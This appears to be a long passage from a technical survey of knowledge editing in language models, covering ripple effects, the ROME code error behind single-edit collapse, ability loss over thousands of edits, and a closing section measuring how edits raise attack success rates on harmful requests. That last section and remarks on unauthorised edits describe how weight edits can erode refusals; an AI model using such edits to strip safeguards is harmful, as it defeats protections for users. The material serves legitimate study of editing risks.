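An edit can also change too little. Cohen and colleagues define the ripple effect of an edit as the set of facts that a model must add, modify or delete to stay consistent with the edit. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 false edits to randomly chosen facts and 1,000 false edits to facts about popular subjects. It tests consequences up to two steps away from the edited fact.

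Three of its tests check whether a model combines the new fact with others. The examples below apply them to the Louvre, and the scores are average accuracies on GPT-2 XL.

| Test | What should follow from the Louvre edit | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | The Louvre is in Italy, because Rome is | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Composition with a fact about the new object | The mayor of the Louvre's city is the mayor of Rome | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
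| Composition with a fact that leads to the subject | The *Mona Lisa* is in Rome, because it hangs in the Louvre | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |

Cohen and colleagues again kept only successful edits and checked that the model could answer the supporting questions before the edit. The low scores therefore don't simply reflect missing knowledge about Rome or the *Mona Lisa*. Models did much better when the test used another name for the subject, with accuracy of at least 86.8 percent in every setting. For example, an edit to "the Louvre" would usually carry over to "Musée du Louvre".

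Facts about famous subjects are harder to update consistently. With ROME on GPT-J, logical generalization was 53.8 percent for random subjects but 5.5 percent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because a model holds more facts that depend on a popular subject. If so, the edits users are most likely to notice are also the most likely to leave contradictions.

When a model gets a consequence of an edit wrong, it usually responds with something other than its old answer. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 such failures for each combination of model and editor. For ROME on the original LLaMA, the model gave its old answer in 20.5 percent of them, something like "unknown" in 45 percent, and a wrong object or unrelated text in 34.5 percent. An incomplete update can therefore also damage an answer that was fine before.

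Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the weights. Cohen and colleagues stated the fact before each question in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". Averaged across the subsets, this beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX. The models can therefore reason from a new fact to some extent, but often don't after a weight edit. ROME also worked better on larger models, at least among those with 345 million to 20 billion weights.

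Edited models fail more often as questions require more reasoning steps, a finding that *RIPPLECOT* (2024) summarizes. MQuAKE, a benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, uses questions that need two, three or four steps. For the Louvre edit, one such question would be "What is the official language of the country where the *Mona Lisa* hangs?" Hsueh and colleagues list multi-hop accuracies of 7.6 percent for ROME and 8.1 percent for MEMIT, against 51 and 53 percent on one-step questions. Even IKE, an in-context editor, reaches only 8.3 percent on the multi-hop questions. Their table has no row for an unedited model, so it does not show how much of the difficulty comes from editing and how much from the questions.

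If an edit moves the Louvre to Rome, the reverse question is which famous museum stands in Rome. Hsueh and colleagues report success rates on reversed relations of 93 percent for IKE, 46 percent for ROME, 48 percent for MEMIT and zero for MEND. ROME's formula would suggest a lower rate, because a question that names only Rome does not contain the key for the Louvre. The test is fairest for relations with a single answer in each direction. Rome has many museums, so a model that names another one has not necessarily contradicted the edit.

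According to *ChainEdit* (2025), Qin and colleagues used a measure called GradSim to study why an edit carries over to some related facts and not others. GradSim compares the gradients of the edited fact and a related fact, meaning the directions in which training on each would move the weights. If the directions are similar, a change that teaches one fact should help to teach the other. Logically related facts don't always have similar gradients. For example, "the Louvre is in Rome" entails "the Louvre is in Italy", but the two sentences may require quite different changes to the weights.

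### Conflicts and distorted knowledge

A model that updates one fact but not its consequences can contradict itself. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested for this by using AlphaEdit to edit models with 1 billion to 123 billion weights. They had GPT-4o arrange facts from biology, economics, history and physics into hierarchies, from broad concepts down to specific facts. They edited facts at each level and tested related ones with four-choice questions. They report that edits also changed related facts that should have stayed the same, and that models often gave the old answer when a question reversed the edited relation.

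These results are less firm than the range of models suggests. Guessing among four options gives an accuracy of 25 percent, and many of the reported accuracies lie between 20 and 35 percent. Luo and colleagues credit AlphaEdit with raising accuracy on the targeted subject to 25 percent after ten examples on Llama 3 8B, which is no better than guessing. Their conflict rate, the share of questions on which a model supports inconsistent statements, also stays between about 22 and 30 percent. They write in the introduction that edits spread most at the higher levels of the hierarchy, but in the results section that edits spread most at the lower levels.

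Two edits can also conflict with each other, and an editing method that writes each fact accurately can still handle the pair badly. Suppose one edit places the Louvre in Rome and a later one places the *Mona Lisa* in Madrid. If the model still places the painting in the Louvre, the three statements cannot all be true. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing* (Li and colleagues, as summarized by Hsueh and colleagues) introduced a benchmark for such cases called ConflictEdit. On its conflict score, where higher is better, MEND reaches 88.9, ROME 65.9 and MEMIT 51.4 when one edit contradicts the reverse of another.

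In the same paper, Li and colleagues study a less visible kind of damage, which they call knowledge distortion. Many relations have several correct objects, such as the books a novelist has written, and editing one may change how likely the model is to name the others. They measure how much the probabilities shift across the whole set with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They also report a failure rate, the share of cases in which the model overlooks more than half of the objects.

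Hsueh and colleagues compile a table in which the failure rate after repeated edits is 77.6 percent for ROME and 70.4 percent for MEMIT. IKE, which puts the edit in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, has a similar failure rate of 73.0 percent, so much of the effect may come from focusing the model on one answer, whether through the weights or the prompt. With IKE, the effect should end once the edit is removed from the prompt, while an edit to the weights stays in place.

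### How one ROME edit could break a model

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, found a much more drastic failure. They used ROME to give GPT-J one new fact, that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, and the model began to produce meaningless text. Its scores on three standard tasks fell almost to chance.

To find other such cases, they made each CounterFact edit on a fresh copy of GPT-J and measured the model's perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token,

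perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens)),

so a model that predicts human text poorly has a high perplexity. Some edits raised it enormously. The 30 worst edited models also did badly on tests of common sense and text completion. ROME caused collapses on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B as well, though the ZsRE edits to GPT-J caused none.

A model could collapse after an edit and still pass the specificity test. GPT-2 XL passed after an edit that made Microsoft the manufacturer of Apple's product Motion, even though its perplexity was 6,275 and it scored 54.6 percent on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question. The model failed the specificity test after an edit that moved Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto, but its perplexity was 68 and its PIQA score was 70.8 percent.

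The cause was an error in ROME's published code. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, compared the code with the formula in the ROME paper. The formula uses the averaged key k* throughout, but the code replaced it in some places with k_u, the key from the prompt without a random opening. Its actual change to the weights was

Δ = (v* − Wk_u)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk_u).

In the correct formula, the divisor combines k* with itself and cannot be zero or negative. The faulty divisor combines k* with a different vector, k_u, and can be close to zero. If C is the identity matrix, k* = (1, 1) and k_u = (1, −0.9), the correct divisor is 2 and the faulty one is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. For a gap r between the new value and the old one, the correct edit changes the output for an unrelated key (1, 0) by 0.5r, while the faulty edit changes it by 10r. The faulty edit still makes the layer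 return exactly v* for k_u, so checking the output for the edited prompt's own key does not reveal the error.

For most subjects, the two keys are similar and the error does little harm. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a second paper from the group that reported the Twitter case, explains why some subjects are different. On GPT-J, the average divisor was 0.04 for edits that caused a collapse and 12.78 for normal edits, while the numerators differed by less than a factor of two.

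In almost all the harmful edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt, as in "Twitter was acquired by". In these models the first token has no earlier context, and its internal vector differs sharply from those of later tokens. A random opening moves the subject away from the first position, so k* and k_u end up far apart. When the researchers put random text before the problem prompts, the unusual keys disappeared.

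Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral avoid this problem because they insert a special token at the start of every input. When the researchers removed that token, these models collapsed too. Llama 2 also has 21 harmful cases of its own in CounterFact. The subjects in these cases end in a period, and the researchers could not explain why that matters.

Gupta and colleagues corrected the code by using k* everywhere and called the result r-ROME. In 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, r-ROME avoided the extreme weight changes and raised specificity from 75.8 to 80.6 percent, so the error may have harmed some ordinary edits too. Efficacy barely changed, at 99.7 percent. Using k_u everywhere also worked, which confirms that the mismatch between the keys caused the problem, rather than either key on its own.

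In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the same correction lowered the highest perplexity among GPT-J's problem cases from 25,909 to 52, close to the original model's 49. But the corrected editor mostly failed to write the facts in the problem cases, with an efficacy of 31 percent on GPT-J and 5 percent on GPT-2 XL. This was because the test prompts still began with the subject and so produced the unusual key. Adding a random opening to the test prompts raised efficacy to 100 percent on both models, but that would not help a user who types "Twitter was acquired by" with nothing before it.

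Single-edit collapse came from the original implementation of ROME, not from ROME's objective or from knowledge editing in general. It is therefore poor evidence that a single factual edit inevitably disturbs a model's values. Results obtained with the original code may still be affected by this flaw. Models edited with r-ROME also lose general abilities over long sequences of edits, but they do so gradually.

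### When a change counts as a side effect

If an edit places the Louvre in Rome and the model then collapses or gives Rome as Obama's birthplace, the edit has clearly caused damage. Other changes are harder to judge because the edit doesn't specify whether the building moved to Rome or was always there. If it was always there, it is also unclear whether French kings had a palace in Rome. Benchmark designers have to settle such questions before they can count a change as correct or as damage.

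Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that such questions often have no settled answer. They treat editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. In the classical theory, an agent that encounters a contradiction should give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value. Philosophers have proposed many standards for identifying those beliefs but have not agreed on one.

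One example is the statement that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. It would be true if both were American, both Canadian, or both from some other country. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it isn't clear which of these worlds that is. Similarly, if an edit specifies only that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the new address is unclear.

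The right conclusion also depends on what the model already believes, since two rational agents with different beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Hase and colleagues know of no earlier editing study that took a model's background beliefs into account. A surprising answer after an edit might come from a faulty update or from a reasonable inference from an unusual prior belief, and the usual scores don't show which.

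Many consequences of an edit are probabilistic. If a newly discovered animal turns out to be a vertebrate, a model should adjust its estimate of how likely the animal is to be venomous, but even experts may disagree on how much. Some test facts are also vague. CounterFact treats "actor" as the single answer for Tom Hanks's profession, although a web search lists 13 professions for him. An edit also usually comes without a source or surrounding conversation, so nothing indicates whether "The Space Needle is in London" is a correction, a fiction or an attack.

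Editing benchmarks do not distinguish changes a model should accept from changes it should resist, which matters for safety. Hase and colleagues want developers to be able to correct any belief, but they also suggest that models should resist some changes, such as fine-tuning that removes safety guardrails. On the benchmarks, a high efficacy score counts in an editing method's favor whether the new fact comes from the developer or from someone with no right to change the model.

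Hase and colleagues also question whether a language model has a single set of beliefs to revise. It may instead imitate the different authors in its training data, or just store what they wrote. A model trained on fixed text also gets little practice at updating beliefs as the world changes, so there is no strong reason to expect a few optimization steps on one sentence to produce a rational revision. On this view, missing ripple effects may be due to the model's limits as much as to a fault in the editing method.

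To be able to calculate the right answers after an edit, the researchers generated artificial sentences from Wikidata entities with known dependencies. For example, a person's place of education made certain occupations more likely. They trained a language model on these sentences from scratch and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. After each edit, the Bayesian model gave the exact probability that every related statement should have. The edited language model's probabilities consistently diverged from these values. Editing therefore falls short even where the consequences are well defined, so the failures on RippleEdits cannot all be due to the philosophical difficulty.

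Scores for ripple effects depend on someone's decision about what follows from a fact, and that decision is hardest to defend when an edit inserts a false fact about a well-known subject. Edits that insert true, recent facts are easier to judge because researchers can check many of the consequences against the world. Some measures count every difference from the original model as damage, such as the divergence on neighbor prompts or the similarity scores in EVK-Bench. They don't require this decision, but they may penalize legitimate consequences of the edit. A change is most clearly a side effect when no reasonable reading of the new fact could justify it.

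## How repeated edits reduce general abilities

A single edit usually shifts unrelated outputs too little to change an answer, but these shifts accumulate over thousands of edits. In most experiments with long sequences of edits, models get worse at arithmetic, reading comprehension and exam questions, and some eventually produce no usable text.

### How small shifts add up

As an illustration, suppose that each edit moves the layer's output for some unrelated input by 0.01 units, and that a developer makes 2,500 successive edits. If every shift points in the same direction, the total is 2,500 × 0.01 = 25 units. If the directions are random, the shifts largely cancel, and the typical total is √2,500 × 0.01 = 0.5 units. The damage therefore depends on both the size of each shift and how closely the shifts align in direction.

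Real edits probably fall between these extremes. Under ROME's formula, each edit shifts the output for an unrelated key by a multiple of the vector r, the difference between the edited subject's new and old values. Because r differs from fact to fact and the multiple can be negative, many shifts should partly cancel. But the vectors may share a component, for example because every new value has to be strong enough to override the model's earlier answer, and that component can build up over repeated edits.

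ROME and MEMIT also have no term that restores the layer's original outputs. Both formulas assume that the current matrix W is the best fit to the old facts. After 1,000 edits, however, W has changed, so the next edit protects the layer's current outputs, including any accumulated errors. AlphaEdit blocks most change to the outputs for a sample of protected keys at every step, but the outputs for other keys can still drift.

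### What happens to the edited weights

The most visible sign that edits accumulate is that the edited matrix grows. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, tracked the L1 norm of the edited layer in GPT-2 XL, which measures a matrix's size using the absolute values of its entries. Over a sequence of ZsRE edits, the norm rose by 317 percent with ROME and 61 percent with MEMIT. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the norms of the layers they checked by at most 0.27 percent. The comparison is loose because it sets a number of edits against a number of training batches, but the gap is very large. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) also reports that the edited layers of GPT-2 XL grew after 100, 500 and 2,000 edits, while the norms of the other matrices stayed constant.

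Growth matters because each layer adds its output to the hidden state. Suppose, for simplicity, that ten layers each contribute one unit in the same direction. If editing quadruples the length of one layer's output, that layer's share rises from 10 percent to 4/13, or about 31 percent, and the shares of the other nine shrink. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) call this "importance hacking" in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, and argue that locate-and-edit methods succeed partly because the edited layers come to dominate the model's output.

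A second measure is the condition number of the edited matrix,

κ(W) = σ_max / σ_min,

where σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest factors by which W stretches a vector. A high condition number means that a small error in the input can greatly distort the output. For example, the matrix diag(100, 1) has a condition number of 100. It leaves the vector (0, 1) unchanged but turns the vector (0.01, 1) into (1, 1), so a 1 percent change in the input becomes a 100 percent change in the output. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, followed the condition number through CounterFact edits to Llama 2 7B with three editing methods. A sharp rise often came with a rapid loss of general abilities.

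Xu and colleagues also looked at the vectors that the edited layer outputs. They ran 200 prompts from an ordinary task through a model before and after editing and reduced the vectors to two dimensions. A straight line could separate most of the edited model's vectors from the original's, even though the prompts had nothing to do with the edits. As the researchers set more columns of the weight change to zero, the vectors moved back toward their original positions, which links the drift to the size of the change. Removing part of an update presumably also removes part of the edit, so this result doesn't show that an editor can avoid the drift without weakening the edit.

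These signs accompany the loss of abilities, but that alone does not prove that they cause it. Limiting them provides somewhat stronger evidence. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports that rescaling each new value vector to a normal length delays degradation by more than a factor of four on average. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) describes collapse as a systematic drift away from the original model, which would mean that the shifts from real edits are closer to agreeing than to being random.

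### The first tests of general abilities

Until early 2024, researchers judged editing methods mainly on efficacy, generalization and specificity. In *Model Editing Can Hurt General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether edited models could still perform general tasks. They made ZsRE edits to GPT-2 XL, the first LLaMA 7B and Llama 2 7B, then tested the models on eight tasks without giving worked examples. The tasks included arithmetic word problems, question answering, summarizing, choosing a reply in a dialogue and judging the sentiment of a review.

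The worst results came from KN (Knowledge Neurons), a method that searches for individual neurons associated with a fact and changes their weights. One KN edit reduced the scores of GPT-2 XL and LLaMA to near zero on every task, and two edits did the same to Llama 2. With ROME, scores fluctuated but fell as the edits continued. Gu and colleagues concluded that the field was improving models' factual accuracy by methods that harmed their other abilities.

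Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) tracked the decline more closely in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*. They drew four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact facts, with no repeated subjects, and edited the facts into GPT-J and GPT-2 XL one at a time. About every ten edits, they tested the model on sentiment, paraphrase, inference and grammar, using 200 examples per task.

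With ROME, the models declined in two phases. In the first, called gradual forgetting, task scores slowly fell and the model lost some of its earlier edits. Every edited fact had a different subject, so each loss was caused by an edit to another subject. In the second phase, catastrophic forgetting, the model lost nearly all its earlier edits after a single further edit, failed every task and became harder to edit. This happened after as few as 100 edits in one sample and as many as 1,000 in another.

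The distance between the edited matrix and the original grew slowly in the first phase and jumped at the collapse. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to a loss of compatibility between layers. Training had adjusted the layers to one another, but editing changes only one of them, and eventually the later layers can no longer use its output.

This explanation fits the gradual phase better than the sudden one. When Gupta and colleagues applied an edit that had triggered a collapse to an unedited model, it still broke the model. On average, such "disabling edits" moved the matrix about 400 times as far as normal edits. (The paper reports a ratio of three orders of magnitude, but its distances of 3.339 × 10⁻⁴ and 8.156 × 10⁻⁷ give 409.) The researchers used ROME's original code, so the faulty divisor that *Rebuilding ROME* identified very likely explains these edits. The slow decline is better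 evidence that repeated editing is itself harmful, since it also occurs with r-ROME.

MEMIT's collapse seems to come from accumulated edits. Gupta and colleagues used MEMIT to write 2,000 facts into GPT-J one at a time, and catastrophic forgetting began after about 1,400. The fact that coincided with the collapse caused no such damage when they wrote it as the first edit. GPT-J also forgot only about a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME, and its task scores held steady while the edits accumulated. GPT-2 XL was less robust and lost its ability to recognize paraphrases long before it collapsed.

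### From dozens of edits to 10,000

Li and colleagues ran the broadest of the early comparisons, testing base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, along with GPT-2 XL and the Pythia family. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests rather than only continue text. The team edited facts from CounterFact into the models one at a time and measured general abilities with four tests: MMLU, BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and CommonsenseQA.

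The table shows the MMLU accuracy of the base Llama 2 7B, which scored 45.9 percent before editing. PMET is another locate-and-edit method.

| Editor | 10 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 500 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GRACE | 42.7% | 24.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ROME | 45.7% | 27.0% | 0.1% | not tested | not tested |
| MEMIT | 45.7% | 45.7% | 44.3% | 0% | 0% |
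| PMET | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.6% | 45.7% |
| MEND | 45.7% | 45.9% | 45.8% | 45.8% | 45.7% |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25 percent, and the model scored close to that after 50 ROME edits. A score of zero indicates a different failure. Li and colleagues had the model write out its answers, so a model that can no longer write an answer scores zero.

Li and colleagues conclude that most editors are safe for a few dozen edits and only a few are safe for thousands. The exceptions depend heavily on the model. PMET left Llama 2 almost unharmed after 1,000 edits, but Mistral 7B scored zero on all four tests after 20 PMET edits, and GPT-2 XL did so after 50. MEMIT had ruined Llama 2 by 500 edits but left GPT-2 XL at 21 percent on MMLU after 1,000, the same as before editing. That score is below the guessing rate, however, so GPT-2 XL had little ability to lose.

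The table's results for MEND and GRACE call for careful interpretation. Li and colleagues measured the model's abilities, not whether the edits worked, so MEND's steady scores don't show that its edits were still in place. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments on GPT-J, MEND could not make successive edits reliably, lost earlier edits almost immediately, and caused a sudden drop in performance on ordinary tasks. GRACE leaves the original weights unchanged, so its fall to zero is odd and may reflect a poorly chosen radius.

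One GSM8K problem illustrates the decline. A program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second, and 30 percent fewer than that in the third. The unedited Llama 2 calculates 60 + 180 + 126 = 366. After 50 MEMIT edits, it still finds 180 and 126 but leaves out the first month and answers 306. After 100 MEMIT edits, it gives only the last month's figure, 126. After 50 ROME edits, the model multiplies 3 by 3 and answers 9, and after 100 ROME edits it no longer gives a usable response. The early errors are fluent and look like ordinary mistakes, so a user would have no reason to suspect that the model had been edited.

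Li and colleagues used ROME, MEMIT and PMET to make 10,000 sequential edits to Llama, Mistral and GPT-2 XL. The edited models answered every input with an empty string or random characters, which the researchers call the "muting effect".

They also report that instruction-tuned models decline more slowly than base models. The Mistral results support this for two of the editors. After 50 ROME edits, the base version lost 38 percent of its MMLU score and the instruction-tuned version lost 23 percent. After 20 PMET edits, the base version scored zero while the tuned version was unharmed. With MEMIT, the tuned version declined faster. After 100 edits, it scored zero on MMLU, while the base version still scored 24.6 percent.

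The evidence from Llama 2 is mixed too. After 100 MEMIT edits, the chat version had lost 9 percent of its GSM8K score and the base version 32 percent. With ROME, the two versions have nearly identical scores at every step. Both score 15.3 percent on GSM8K after one edit, although the unedited chat model scored 20.3 and the base model 14.4. The simplest explanation would be that the base model's ROME scores were reported for the chat model by mistake. Instruction tuning may well slow the decline, but these figures don't show that it generally does.

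The evidence that larger models resist editing better is even weaker. After ten ROME edits, the Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters scored zero on MMLU. The 1-billion and 2.8-billion models scored 25.5 and 22.7 percent, but the 6.9-billion and 12-billion models scored only 1.9 and 2.6 percent, so performance did not rise steadily with size. With MEMIT, no model showed a clear loss after 100 edits. However, all the unedited Pythia models score close to the guessing rate on MMLU, so the test could hardly detect a moderate loss. The MEMIT results for the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion models are also identical to the last digit in every test, which suggests a copying error.

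Li and colleagues found that editing affects different abilities about equally, which is roughly true for Llama 2 once the damage is severe. But in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, ten ROME edits cut the BBH score from 25.4 to 0.5 percent without changing the MMLU score, so a developer who monitored only MMLU would have missed the damage.

### AlphaEdit beyond 3,000 edits

AlphaEdit's projection is meant to prevent this decline, and Fang and colleagues showed that models' abilities stayed stable after as many as 3,000 edits. In 2026, two independent researchers, Suresh and Hariharan, extended the test to 10,000 edits in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They ran the official code on GPT-J, GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, writing CounterFact facts in batches of 100 and testing the models' abilities after every 1,000 edits.

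Llama 3 8B largely kept its scores on MMLU and on tests of sentiment, grammar and inference up to about 3,000 edits. The edits still had side effects, since CounterFact specificity had already fallen from 89.5 to 69.0 percent after 2,000 edits.

Scores on several tests then declined steadily, starting somewhere between 5,000 and 7,000 edits. By 10,000, Llama 3 8B's MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1. These are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading comprehension questions, the model's score fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, with a sharp drop after about 5,000 edits. Its XSTest score fell at about the same point. Llama 3.2 3B's BoolQ score collapsed within the first few thousand edits.

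GPT-J and GPT-2 XL declined less on most tests, but they also started with lower scores. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which the model picks the best ending for a passage, they scored poorly throughout, so their scores had little room to fall. Llama 3 8B gradually fell to similar scores. GPT-2 XL's BoolQ score dropped after the first 1,000 to 2,000 edits and later recovered. None of the models showed the abrupt fall to zero that Li and colleagues found with ROME and MEMIT, which partly supports the central claim for AlphaEdit.

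The efficacy scores from the same sequences are much harder to interpret.

| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |

A model with random preferences would score about 50 percent on this two-way test. At 5,000 edits, all four models scored close to that, and their generalization and specificity scores were also near 50 percent. Yet by 10,000 edits, GPT-J had returned to 97.8 percent. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the shared drop might reflect a null space that has filled up. They say they don't know whether GPT-J really recovered or the evaluation went wrong.

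A real recovery is hard to reconcile with how AlphaEdit works. The score at 10,000 edits appears to cover all the facts written so far. Even if all of the last 5,000 edits had succeeded, GPT-J's score on the first 5,000 would have had to rise from 48.3 percent to at least 95.6 percent for the overall score to reach 97.8 percent. But AlphaEdit's formula penalizes any change to the layer's output for facts from earlier steps. If those outputs were already wrong after 5,000 edits, later updates should have tended to keep them wrong.

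The ability test results are also hard to reconcile with a collapse at 5,000 edits, because GPT-J declined only gradually on these tests and Llama 3 8B had its sharpest losses later. A fault in the 5,000-edit evaluation would explain both the shared score near 49 percent and GPT-J's apparent recovery, but not why GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 3B stayed near 50 percent at 10,000 edits. The evidence for Llama 3 8B's decline is stronger because the decline appears on several benchmarks and across several measurements.

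Suresh and Hariharan also found that, even in the shorter sequences, the code's text-generation function could misalign prompts of different lengths and produce incoherent output. Replacing the function seemed to fix the unedited models, but the edited models' text was still incoherent after 2,000 edits, even though their efficacy, generalization and specificity matched the published values. They could not tell whether the editing or a remaining software fault was responsible. If it was the editing, a model could pass every probability-based test and still be unable to write a coherent answer.

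### Failures on Phi-3 and Gemma-2

AlphaEdit's results also depend on the model's design. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, its efficacy was 99.8 percent on Qwen 2.5 3B and 91.7 percent on Llama 3.2 1B, but 48.9 percent on Phi-3 3.8B and 45.3 percent on Gemma-2 2B. On ZsRE, its efficacy was zero on Phi-3 and 0.4 percent on Gemma-2.

Phi-3 combines several weight matrices that most models keep separate, some in the attention module and some in the first half of the feed-forward module. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that this may disrupt the search for the subject's key, so that AlphaEdit computes its null space from irrelevant vectors. This explanation is uncertain because the matrix that AlphaEdit edits, in the second half of the feed-forward module, is not one of the combined ones. Before any editing, Phi-3 also preferred the false object in 46 percent of tests, compared with 8 to 22 percent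 for the other models, and gave "Paris" and "Berlin" about the same probability in a check that Gemma-2 passed easily. Suresh and Hariharan say the evaluation worked correctly, but scores this close to chance make a fault in the test hard to rule out.

The researchers found and corrected a fault in the code for Gemma-2. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, had added a start marker to each target word, so the code was reading the wrong probabilities. The edits still failed after this fix. The researchers attribute the failure to a normalization step. Gemma-2 normalizes the output of the feed-forward module before adding it to the hidden state, but AlphaEdit assumes that the output is added unchanged.

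A small example shows why normalization could matter. Suppose it rescales every output to length 5, and a layer returns (3, 4), which already has that length. An edit adds (0, 8), giving (3, 12), which normalization shrinks to about (1.2, 4.9). The second component rises by about 0.9 instead of the intended 8, and the first falls from 3 to 1.2, although the edit was supposed to leave it unchanged. Nobody has yet tested this explanation, for instance by adapting the formula to include the normalization.

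An edit can damage a model's unrelated answers even when it fails to write the intended fact. AlphaEdit wrote almost none of the intended facts into Gemma-2, yet specificity, which measures whether unrelated answers stay the same, fell from 86.1 to 55.2 percent on CounterFact and from 12.4 to 0.5 percent on ZsRE.

### Batch size and the number of updates

Studies usually report the number of facts edited, but damage may depend more on how many times the editor updates the weights. Li and colleagues edited one fact at a time, so 10,000 edits took 10,000 updates, while Suresh and Hariharan edited 100 facts at a time and made the same number of edits in 100 updates. Comparing the muted models in the first study with the gradual decline in the second could therefore exaggerate AlphaEdit's advantage over ROME and MEMIT.

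Larger batches should reduce one source of error. MEMIT computes every new value in a single batch on the unedited model, whereas in a sequence it computes later values on a model that earlier edits have already changed, so errors can compound. Larger batches would also save time. Li and colleagues estimate that 10,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 2 7B take about 120 hours on one GPU.

Gu and colleagues found that when MEND or MEMIT wrote a single batch of facts into an unedited model, larger batches mostly did more damage to its general abilities. Larger batches contain more facts, so this result doesn't separate the effect of batching from the effect of editing more facts. When they applied batches in sequence, general abilities declined as the edits accumulated, much as they did with facts edited one at a time.

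Suresh and Hariharan kept the batch size at 100 throughout, though they acknowledge that a different batch size or order of facts might move the point at which AlphaEdit begins to fail. A clearer test would be to write the same 10,000 facts in batches of 1, 100 and 10,000 and compare the resulting models.

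## How harmless fact edits affect refusal and other safety behavior

Long sequences of edits make models worse at arithmetic and reading, and can also make them refuse harmful requests less reliably. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. In small open models, ASR stays roughly the same after about 1,000 harmless edits. After 2,000 or more, it rises by several percentage points with some editing methods and barely changes with others. Fifty harmful edits can weaken safety more than 2,000 harmless ones.

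### Measuring refusal after every 500 edits

In *SAME*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured ASR over sequences of up to 3,500 harmless edits, which wrote false facts from CounterFact into two chat models with safety training, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 4B Instruct. They designed their own editor, SAME, to protect refusals, but they also tested the existing editors AlphaEdit, MEMIT and NSE (neuron-level sequential editing), a newer locate-and-edit method for long sequences.

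At regular intervals, they gave the edited model a set of harmful requests, and a classifier labeled each answer safe or unsafe. The classifier comes from *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which reports an accuracy of about 97 percent. In some experiments, GPT-5 also scored each answer, with higher scores for more harmful answers.

The table shows ASR in percent. On Qwen3, the model collapsed after 3,500 AlphaEdit edits, so that cell has no figure.

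| Model and editor | Unedited | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 3,000 | 3,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 12.3 | 12.3 | 14.0 | 16.7 | 21.0 | 17.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 12.3 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 12.7 | 13.3 | 14.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B, NSE | 12.3 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 13.1 | 13.0 | 16.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B, AlphaEdit | 9.7 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 14.0 | 12.6 | 15.6 | collapsed |
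| Qwen3 4B, MEMIT | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, NSE | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 10.7 | 12.0 | 13.4 | 17.4 |

The unedited Llama model gave unsafe answers to about one in eight harmful requests, and after 2,000 AlphaEdit edits it did so for about one in five. Nothing in CounterFact implies that a model should help with a crime, so any real increase is a side effect.

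The shortest sequence has 500 edits, so these figures mainly test the claim about scale. They also suggest that a single typical edit has very little effect on refusal, because 500 edits together changed ASR by less than two points in every case. They can't rule out a rare edit that does real damage.

### How much of the increase is noise?

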